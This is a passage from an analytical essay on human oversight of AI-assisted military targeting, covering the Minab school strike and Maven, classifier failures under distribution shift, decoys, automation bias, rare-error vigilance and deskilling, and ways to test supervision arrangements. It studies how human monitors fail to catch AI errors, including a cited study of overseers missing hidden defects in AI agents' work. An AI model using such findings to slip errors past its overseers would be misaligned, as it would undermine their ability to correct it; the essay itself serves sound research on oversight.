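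In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave a more complicated account, which the Los Angeles Times published. They agreed that the intelligence was outdated. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it's not clear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

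The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People made the original error and left it in the database, as Albergotti's sources said. Others may then have failed to look for such errors because they thought the software was doing it. If so, this was a form of automation bias in which the staff relied on the machine for a check it wasn't making. But both accounts come from unnamed people, and officials at a command under investigation may have reasons to share the blame with a contractor.

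The official findings on the Iran school strike remain unpublished. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026) reported that the government had still not named the causes of the strike. In conclusions published in September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The finding on verification concerns a legal duty and doesn't establish whether a person or a program would have checked the target better.

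Maven alone, working from the same database, would presumably have recommended the school too, since it did so with people involved. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the change. Albergotti's sources said the military has such software and uses it when a reviewer notices something odd, but a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to ask for it. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools have caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many wrong entries the tools miss, or whether they would have flagged this one.

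It is just as hard to tell whether a better-placed human reviewer would have helped. The Pentagon had specialists in reducing civilian harm, whose work included mapping the civilians around a target, but it had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school. Only the analyst who had seen the changes in 2019 clearly had the right information, and the process did not get it to whoever approved the strike.

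### Approval as a check

The witnesses Oliverio heard in Congress doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control, and these cases show two ways it can fail. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The people who approved the Minab strike may have had longer, but more time wouldn't have helped if all they saw was the database entry. In either situation, human approval shows who is responsible for the strike but doesn't make the identification more accurate.

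Time and direct observation don't guarantee accuracy either. In August 2021, an American drone crew and its commanders watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, decided its driver was a terrorist, and killed him and nine other civilians. They had kept interpreting ordinary errands as preparations for an attack, much as the Vincennes crew interpreted readings to fit their belief that they were tracking an F-14. Someone who hadn't heard the theory might have helped them more than another hour of watching.

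The War on the Rocks essay accepts that current review can't keep pace with AI-supported targeting, but argues for redesigning the review process. Its main proposal is to use AI as a "red team" that tests every recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria and reports the results to the commander. Such a system could check 5,000 nominations without fatigue, leaving people more time for the doubtful ones.

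The essay also concedes that software that sorts the options can determine which ones a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning may use up the time it saved. It adds that commanders may defer to the critic as readily as to the original recommendation. Minab suggests another problem, which is that a critic that reads the same database as the targeting software will repeat the software's mistakes, for the same reason that three copies of one classifier are no better than one. The critic needs other evidence, such as new satellite images, business listings or the notes of an analyst in an unconnected system.

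Armies could test a redesigned review without waiting for another disaster. Before an exercise, they could add known schools and clinics, with outdated military labels, to the target list. They could then count how many of these sites the software catches alone, how many reviewers catch using the software, and how many genuine targets each method wrongly removes.

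## Deception and unfamiliar conditions

Adding mislabelled schools to an exercise would show whether reviewers catch a kind of mistake the army already knows about, but an enemy looks for mistakes the army hasn't found. If a classifier fails on a certain type of camouflage, the enemy has good reason to find out which type and use it, so accuracy on a test range will tend to overstate accuracy in a war. This is a reason to keep a human operator as a safeguard, because she will also make mistakes, but on different images.

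An operator who can override a machine can correct some of its errors in unfamiliar conditions, but she may also make the team less accurate in familiar ones. Suppose the machine alone is right 98% of the time in familiar conditions and 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, while the team is right 96% and 60% of the time. The team is then more accurate overall if more than about 6% of cases are unfamiliar, and an enemy can deliberately increase that share. If the operator mostly goes along with the failing machine, so that the team is right only 45% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, the break-even share rises to about 12%.

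Adding a human operator as a safeguard against unfamiliar conditions helps only if classifiers get much worse in those conditions, people's performance declines less, and the operator notices the problem before the weapon fires.

### Classifiers in new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a classifier learned and those in which it is used. It can occur without any action by an enemy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that did well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. According to Air Force Times, Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that the program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

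The 90% is the program's estimate of its own accuracy, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how far its accuracy fell. Simpson still found the program's confidence more worrying than its errors, and a supervisor would have seen a high confidence score beside a wrong label.

Press figures for Maven suggest similar falls in accuracy. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites Bloomberg's report that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, but only 30% in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the success rate of some models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives a false alarm rate.

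They also describe software that engineers later changed. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven wasn't adapted to snow or even to tanks. Staff collected more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight.

Retraining depends on having the right images. Ratches notes that the same vehicle can look different to an infrared sensor by day and by night, after rain, or after it has fired, and that nobody can photograph every combination. Rivals also hide what their equipment can do. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) raises this problem for identification software on the F-35. Simulated images can fill some of the gaps. But in tests that Ratches describes, algorithms had very different false alarm rates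 on simulated and real images, even though they detected about the same share of targets in both. An army that relied on simulation might therefore misjudge how often its software mistakes lorries for launchers.

### People in new conditions

York gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow, so Maven's 30% in snow can't be fairly compared with the 84% York gives for soldiers. If snow halved the soldiers' accuracy, as it did Maven's, they would be right 42% of the time, and their lead over Maven would shrink from 24 points to 12. The soldiers also beat Maven in ordinary conditions, so these figures are not evidence that Maven needs a person only in bad conditions.

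Laboratory comparisons are better controlled, though they use everyday objects. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 neural networks on 17 sets of unusual or distorted images. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog.

A few years earlier, people had been far better than networks at such tasks, but by 2021 the best networks did better than people on 12 of the 17 image sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images, and images that gave one object the surface texture of another. More training data narrowed the gap more than new network designs did. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better if they had seen the images for longer.

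Some of the networks' progress may have come from familiarity with blur and noise, which are common in the web images they learned from. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures. Nineteen students had two and a half seconds to view each image. The best network performed about as well as the best student on three of the distortions and far better on the other three.

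That comparison uses whichever network did best on each distortion, but an army has to choose its software before it knows what the enemy will do. In the same study, retraining one network on images with these distortions raised its average accuracy across the six from 57% to 88%. If military classifiers respond similarly, a person would be most useful between the enemy's first use of a trick and the next software update.

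Results for current vision-language models, which take both images and text, are mixed. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how observers group the elements of a picture. People were right 72% of the time, GPT-5 79% and Claude Sonnet 5 about 83%, though the uncertainty interval for GPT-5 includes the human score. Camouflage works partly by disrupting this kind of grouping, so the result is mildly encouraging for machines. But *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found that some kinds of resizing and warping cut the accuracy of open models by up to 34 percentage points. It did not test people on the same images.

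### Do they fail on the same images?

The insurance is worth less if people and machines fail on the same images. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The measure is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures overlap no more than expected by chance.

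Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and networks. If a person and a network are each right on 80% of images, the person is right on 80% of the network's errors at a value of 0, but on only 48% at 0.4. Even at 0.4, she could override the network and correct many of its errors if she knew which answers to doubt.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data from Geirhos and colleagues' experiments and found that no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another, though vision-language models were the most consistent in coming close. Geirhos and colleagues had found that most networks made similar errors, even when their designs were quite different, possibly because they had learned the same shortcuts from similar data. A person may therefore be better than a second network at catching a network's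 errors.

On the five sets where people still outperformed the networks, however, the more accurate networks also made errors more like people's. So as software improves on blurred images and silhouettes, an operator may correct a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

### Images altered to mislead a machine

Enemies choose their distortions to cause errors. Small alterations that a person would barely notice can make a network mislabel an image, which seems to be the strongest argument for keeping a human supervisor. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such alterations also mislead people. They altered images so that several networks misread them, showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second each, and asked them to choose between two labels. People made more mistakes on these images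 than on images with a comparable but harmless alteration.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, gave people more time and a different task. Participants saw images that a network had mislabelled and guessed which label it had chosen. When choosing between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's about three-quarters of the time. This suggests that an operator could learn to anticipate some of a machine's mistakes.

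Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran new experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found much weaker agreement between people and machines, which depended on the images and on the labels people could choose from. Zhou and Firestone's participants also knew that they were guessing a machine's answer, whereas an operator has to suspect a mistake before she can ask what caused it.

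The two original experiments are compatible, because Elsayed and colleagues didn't show that the alterations mislead people who can look for as long as they like, and Zhou and Firestone didn't test people under pressure. An analyst with several minutes is probably well protected against this kind of deception. A gunner with five seconds has much longer than Elsayed and colleagues' participants had, but also has other things to do.

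### Decoys that fool people

Armies used decoys to deceive people long before machines classified targets. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Yugoslav forces put out dummy tanks, guns and bridges, and pilots bombed some of them from high altitude. Barry and Thomas (2000), in Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, reported that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground found 14 destroyed tanks, against an early claim of about 120. NATO's later official count was 93. Decoys explain only part of the difference, since pilots can also miss or hit the same tank twice, and the Yugoslav army could have removed wrecks before anyone counted them.

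In 2022, Ukraine built wooden replicas of American rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted the replicas and transmitted their positions. Ukrainian officials said the replicas had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks (Hudson, 2022, *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system*, The Washington Post).

Neither case shows that software would have done better, and nobody counted the decoys that pilots and drone crews recognized. Software can also mistake the same decoys for real targets. In a 2020 exercise described in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, soldiers and Marines used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in satellite images. The inflatable presumably stood in for a real tank, so finding it was the aim, but in a war the same detection would be a false alarm.

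People can also miss a concealed target that a machine detects. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts an early raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is one success for software whose detections were wrong more than half the time, but it shows that people may also need a safeguard against their own errors.

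Machines are also getting better at recognizing AI-generated faces. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 told generated faces from real ones with higher accuracy and sensitivity than the average young adult. The result may not carry over to a decoy as different as a wooden launcher.

### When another sensor beats both

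A decoy that looks exactly like a launcher in a photograph will fool both a careful analyst and an excellent classifier, because the photograph doesn't show any difference. Dougherty concluded in 2005 that no single sensor could reliably detect every class of target through camouflage and deception. A second sensor that measures heat, radar reflections or sound may detect what the first one missed. Ratches gives the example of freshly dug earth over a buried bomb, which has a different spectral signature from undisturbed soil.

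Suppose 90% of decoys pass as real in a photograph, whether a person or a machine examines it. The army then adds a heat sensor, which 20% of decoys and 95% of real launchers pass. If the two sensors err independently and a target must pass both, only 18% of decoys get through, but the army also misses 5% of the launchers it would have identified from the photograph alone. Having a second person examine the same photograph would screen out far fewer decoys than adding the heat sensor.

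Extra sensors are therefore a better investment than adding a person when the image lacks the information needed to identify the target. A person is more useful when the image contains that information but the classifier never learned to use it, such as when a tank it was trained to recognize appears in unfamiliar snow. An enemy can respond to extra sensors by building decoys that imitate heat as well as shape, but these probably cost more, so the enemy can afford fewer of them.

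### Noticing in time

An operator can correct a failing machine only if something makes her doubt it, and how bad an image looks is a poor guide to when she should. Saxena and colleagues found that a mild blur, like that of textured glass, reduced models' accuracy by about eight points on average, while severe darkening reduced it by less than two.

People recognize some kinds of image damage that models often miss. In *DistortBench* (2026), the majority answer of three people identified artificial smoothing in 83% of the images that had it, while models averaged 26%. But people identified white noise in only 38% of cases. The test had 256 images for 27 kinds of distortion, so each percentage is based on very few images.

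Experiments give little evidence that people notice by themselves when an AI's advice becomes less reliable on cases unlike its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, asked people to predict reoffending or identify someone's profession from a biography. Only some of the cases resembled the AI's training data. The AI's lead over people who used its advice was smaller on the unfamiliar cases, but the teams still didn't reliably beat it. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful but did little to improve decisions.

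In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied on a model *more* when the data were unlike its training data. Warning them that the model might do worse on such data reduced their over-reliance. Showing them charts of the data and the model's performance didn't seem to help. The participants were ordinary people making predictions from unfamiliar data, and they may have felt less able to judge the hard cases themselves. A trained observer looking at a tank has more evidence to judge by, as did the child-welfare workers who resisted faulty scores, because they had the caller's own account.

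An operator might be better at noticing that the machine is failing in general than at catching each error. Suppose she records her own answer before seeing the machine's, and they disagree about one vehicle in 20 in familiar conditions but about half in snow. If the unit stops using the machine after four disagreements in any batch of ten vehicles, each batch in familiar conditions has about a one in 1,000 chance of causing a needless stop, while the first ten vehicles in snow have an 83% chance of causing a stop. The unit can apply this rule without knowing who was right. But the rule gives no warning when a decoy fools both the operator and the machine, and the weapon may already have fired at several of the ten vehicles before the unit stops using the machine.

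### Letting the machine decline

A machine can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low. This wouldn't have worked for Simpson's program, which was confident in its wrong answers. Confidence was also largely uninformative in the portrait study, even though the best models outperformed people.

Asking a model how well it will cope doesn't yet solve the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict how much accuracy they would lose as images got worse. For nearly every model, the average loss of the other models was closer to its actual loss than its own prediction was. On four kinds of image damage, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only two and three points further off than that average, compared with 15 points for open models.

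Test records are therefore a better guide to when a model should abstain than the model's own estimate. In Simpson's case, a rule against using the program with an untested sensor or viewing angle would have stopped it without anyone examining an image. Software can apply such a rule and can also flag new images that look unlike the training images.

The insurance example shows what a fairly good detector would be worth. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones, and the operator reviews only the flagged cases, with the same accuracy as before:

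| Arrangement | Correct if 2% of cases are unfamiliar | Correct if 10% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 96.6% | 91.2% |
| Operator reviews everything | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Operator reviews flagged cases | 97.0% | 93.5% |

Reviewing only the flagged cases gives the best result in both columns, as in the earlier deferral example. This advantage depends on the detector, which an enemy can also try to fool. A convincing decoy of a well-known tank looks familiar, so the detector is unlikely to flag it.

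If the machine holds fire on flagged cases, it won't strike a strange-looking lorry by mistake, but an enemy can protect its launchers by making them look strange. Holding fire therefore prevents some wrongful strikes without an operator, though the machine misses more targets. An operator can then catch some of the missed launchers, but each time she authorizes a strike that the machine declined, she also risks hitting something else.

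## What happens to the supervisor as the machine improves

Better software changes the operator's job even if nobody rewrites her instructions. When the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, she goes from meeting one error in ten cases to one in a thousand. The override inequality shows how rarely she can then afford to reverse a correct output, but it treats her own abilities as fixed. In practice she gets less practice at catching errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to catch. (The newer breast-screening software, for example, improved on the cancers radiologists already found but not on those they missed.)

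*Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* cites Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves operators two kinds of task, "to monitor" and "to take over". As the machine improves, people could become worse at both.

### Rare targets

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people search much less accurately when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the effect in airport screeners and drivers.

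Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since a test session differs from a working day in other ways.

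Some machine errors will be rarer than anything in those experiments. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for banned items in a game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

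Part of the effect is that people require stronger evidence before they report a target. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. Pooling several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of error, but it didn't reduce misses when only 10% of images had a target, because individuals in one of the studies already missed more than half of those targets. If three reviewers each miss 60% of targets independently, a majority vote misses 65%.

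Inattention may matter more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Haste may also play a part, since observers can catch some of their misses if allowed to correct their last answer.

### Rare machine errors

An operator who checks a machine's labels is looking for its errors, which may be rare even when launchers are common. If she becomes more reluctant to override, she will miss more errors, but she will also spoil fewer correct outputs. Suppose she can tell the machine's errors from its correct outputs with a d′ of 2.5, and sets her criterion to minimize total errors:

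| Machine's error rate | Machine errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.7% | 50% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 6.5% | 0.003% | 3.5% |

Even this ideal supervisor lets most of a very good machine's errors pass, because the labels she doubts are usually right. Her miss rate can therefore rise even if she hasn't become careless. But she contributes much less if the remaining errors are harder to spot. With a d′ of 1.5 and a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, she would remove less than 0.5% of its errors.

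Inattention also reduces the supervisor's contribution, but it can't by itself make the team worse than the machine alone. If she approves half the cases without looking, she corrects half as many errors and spoils half as many correct outputs. The team does worse than the machine alone only if she overrides it too often or too badly when she does look.

As automation becomes more reliable, people seem to rely on it more, but by less than the improvement warrants, according to research summarized in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. They therefore fall further short of the best possible performance. A supervisor could miss a larger share of the machine's errors than before and still override it too often.

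There is little evidence on how quickly vigilance fades. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The numbers are small and the tasks weren't target identification, but the result suggests that even one correct output can make a supervisor less vigilant. A machine that is wrong once in a thousand cases would usually produce hundreds of correct outputs between errors.

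### When automation fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people notice failures in an automated monitoring system. When participants also had to perform other flight tasks, they detected fewer failures if the system's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of the system's reliability. An analyst who only reviews labels may therefore avoid some of the complacency that would affect a gunner. In later experiments that combined flying with monitoring, realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, which worsened as they gained experience with the system.

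In 2014 Onnasch and co-authors pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the automation did more of the work or took over later stages, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. More automation was associated with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34).

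In the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests an army takes a larger risk when software moves from marking a vehicle to recommending a strike. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and ranks don't show the size of the losses. Jamieson and Skraaning also have reservations about using such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces.

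Those experiments varied how much the automation did but not how accurate it was, and they tested complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than a classifier that keeps producing plausible wrong labels. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

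In the first block, participants with the AI were right 81% of the time, so they made nearly twice as many errors as the AI alone would have. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 58% of the time. They overrode most of its errors but would have done better without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

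Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer stayed about as accurate on their own throughout, but their confidence fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they may have doubted themselves instead of the machine. The experiment can't show how often a hospital would miss a fault, because participants had no extra clinical information or competing tasks, and the AI's decline was much faster than most real declines would be.

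### Skill after routine use

An operator who relies on a machine may also lose the skill she needs to correct it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced software for finding polyps in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After introducing the software, the centres used it only on some dates, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with unaided examinations from roughly the three months after.

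Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After its introduction, doctors working without it found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which was still below the earlier unaided rate, but not statistically significantly so after adjustment. The average number of advanced adenomas found per unaided examination barely changed.

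The study was observational, and the AI wasn't the only change. Poland suspended a screening programme partway through, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thinks fatigue or haste might explain the decline. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped test this.

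Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI. Their measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
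| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's adjusted results differed significantly before and after AI. The inexperienced doctors might have improved over those months anyway, which could hide a loss. Some of them also did few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would suggest a change in effort or attention more than a lasting loss of skill, but the loss could still persist in an army that never switches its software off.

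AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later got better results, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### Countermeasures

An army could add known errors to the operator's queue, with safeguards so that none leads to a shot. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and co-authors tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. For a machine that is wrong 0.1% of the time, the extra false alarms could outnumber the extra errors caught. Even if adding known errors raised the share of machine errors an operator caught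 from 10% to 50%, total errors would increase once she also reversed more than about one extra correct output in 2,500.

Seeded errors are easier to justify as a way to measure operators' performance. A good machine makes too few real errors to show which operators catch them, but 200 seeded errors would clearly distinguish an operator who catches 70% from one who catches 50%. The seeded errors would have to be as hard to spot as the machine's real ones, because easier ones would overstate how well every operator catches real errors.

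Alternating between aided and unaided work has mixed support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittently returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent complacency. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. But the Polish doctors were already alternating, and did nearly half of their examinations without the AI after it was introduced. If the AI did cause their decline, alternation alone didn't prevent it.

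Making an independent judgement first didn't help the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study. When the AI was always wrong, those who answered first ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who answered first could then change their answers, and many must have abandoned correct ones. This is a reason to refer disagreements for discussion, as the Stockholm screening trial did.

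The evidence for feedback is also mixed. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis tentatively linked feedback to better team performance, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* stayed just as confident after seeing that they had missed defects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading people about their performance can help. An army would have good reason not to do this, because operators need accurate feedback to learn when to trust the machine.

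Errors are more common in the operator's queue when she reviews only uncertain cases. In the earlier deferral example, she saw 200 of 10,000 cases, and those 200 contained 50 of the machine's 100 errors. The ideal supervisor with a d′ of 2.5 would lower the error count by about 33 if she reviewed that queue, compared with about 18 if she reviewed all 10,000 cases. This estimate assumes she judges uncertain cases as well as the rest. Reviewing only the queue also leaves the machine's confident errors uncorrected. Radiologists in the Spanish screening trial found more cancers with a similar arrangement, but they also had AI support, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of a shorter queue.

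### From reviewing targets to supervising the system

The operator may keep correcting the machine on individual targets, especially if she has information it lacks. To show that she still helps, an army would have to show that the team makes fewer weighted errors than the machine alone at its best threshold. It would have to repeat the comparison after each major update.

The supervisor might instead stop improving ordinary decisions but still notice when the software fails on a whole class of cases, such as one model of water tanker or any vehicle in snow. An exercise could introduce such a fault without warning and count the wrongful strikes before she stops the system. It should also test an automatic monitor on the same fault. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions because they can track changes across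 many patients. The military equivalent would be a unit that sees results from every aircraft. Its staff would still need enough practice with individual images to recognize a fault when the results look odd.

In a third arrangement, the supervisor doesn't judge individual targets. She decides where, when and against which types of target the machine may fire, and stops it if conditions change. Chess players made a similar change when they began choosing between engines instead of moves. To support this arrangement, researchers would need to find that reviewing each target adds nothing, and that her limits and decisions to stop the machine prevent more harm than fixed rules would. This is difficult to test because she may set limits only once a day, so they would need to simulate many missions.

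The army could compare all three arrangements by running the same missions with the software alone, with an operator who reviews each target, and with a supervisor who sees only summary figures and can change the limits or stop the system. Some missions would contain only the software's ordinary errors, and others would include a fault affecting one class of target. If the reviewer reduces weighted errors in the ordinary missions, she is still correcting individual cases. If she reduces them only when there is a class fault, she is useful for detecting system failures. If the supervisor does at least as well as the reviewer in both kinds of mission, nobody needs to review each target for accuracy. The missions would have to be long because errors must stay rare. At one error in 1,000 cases, 20 operators would each have to review 5,000 cases to encounter about 100 errors in total.
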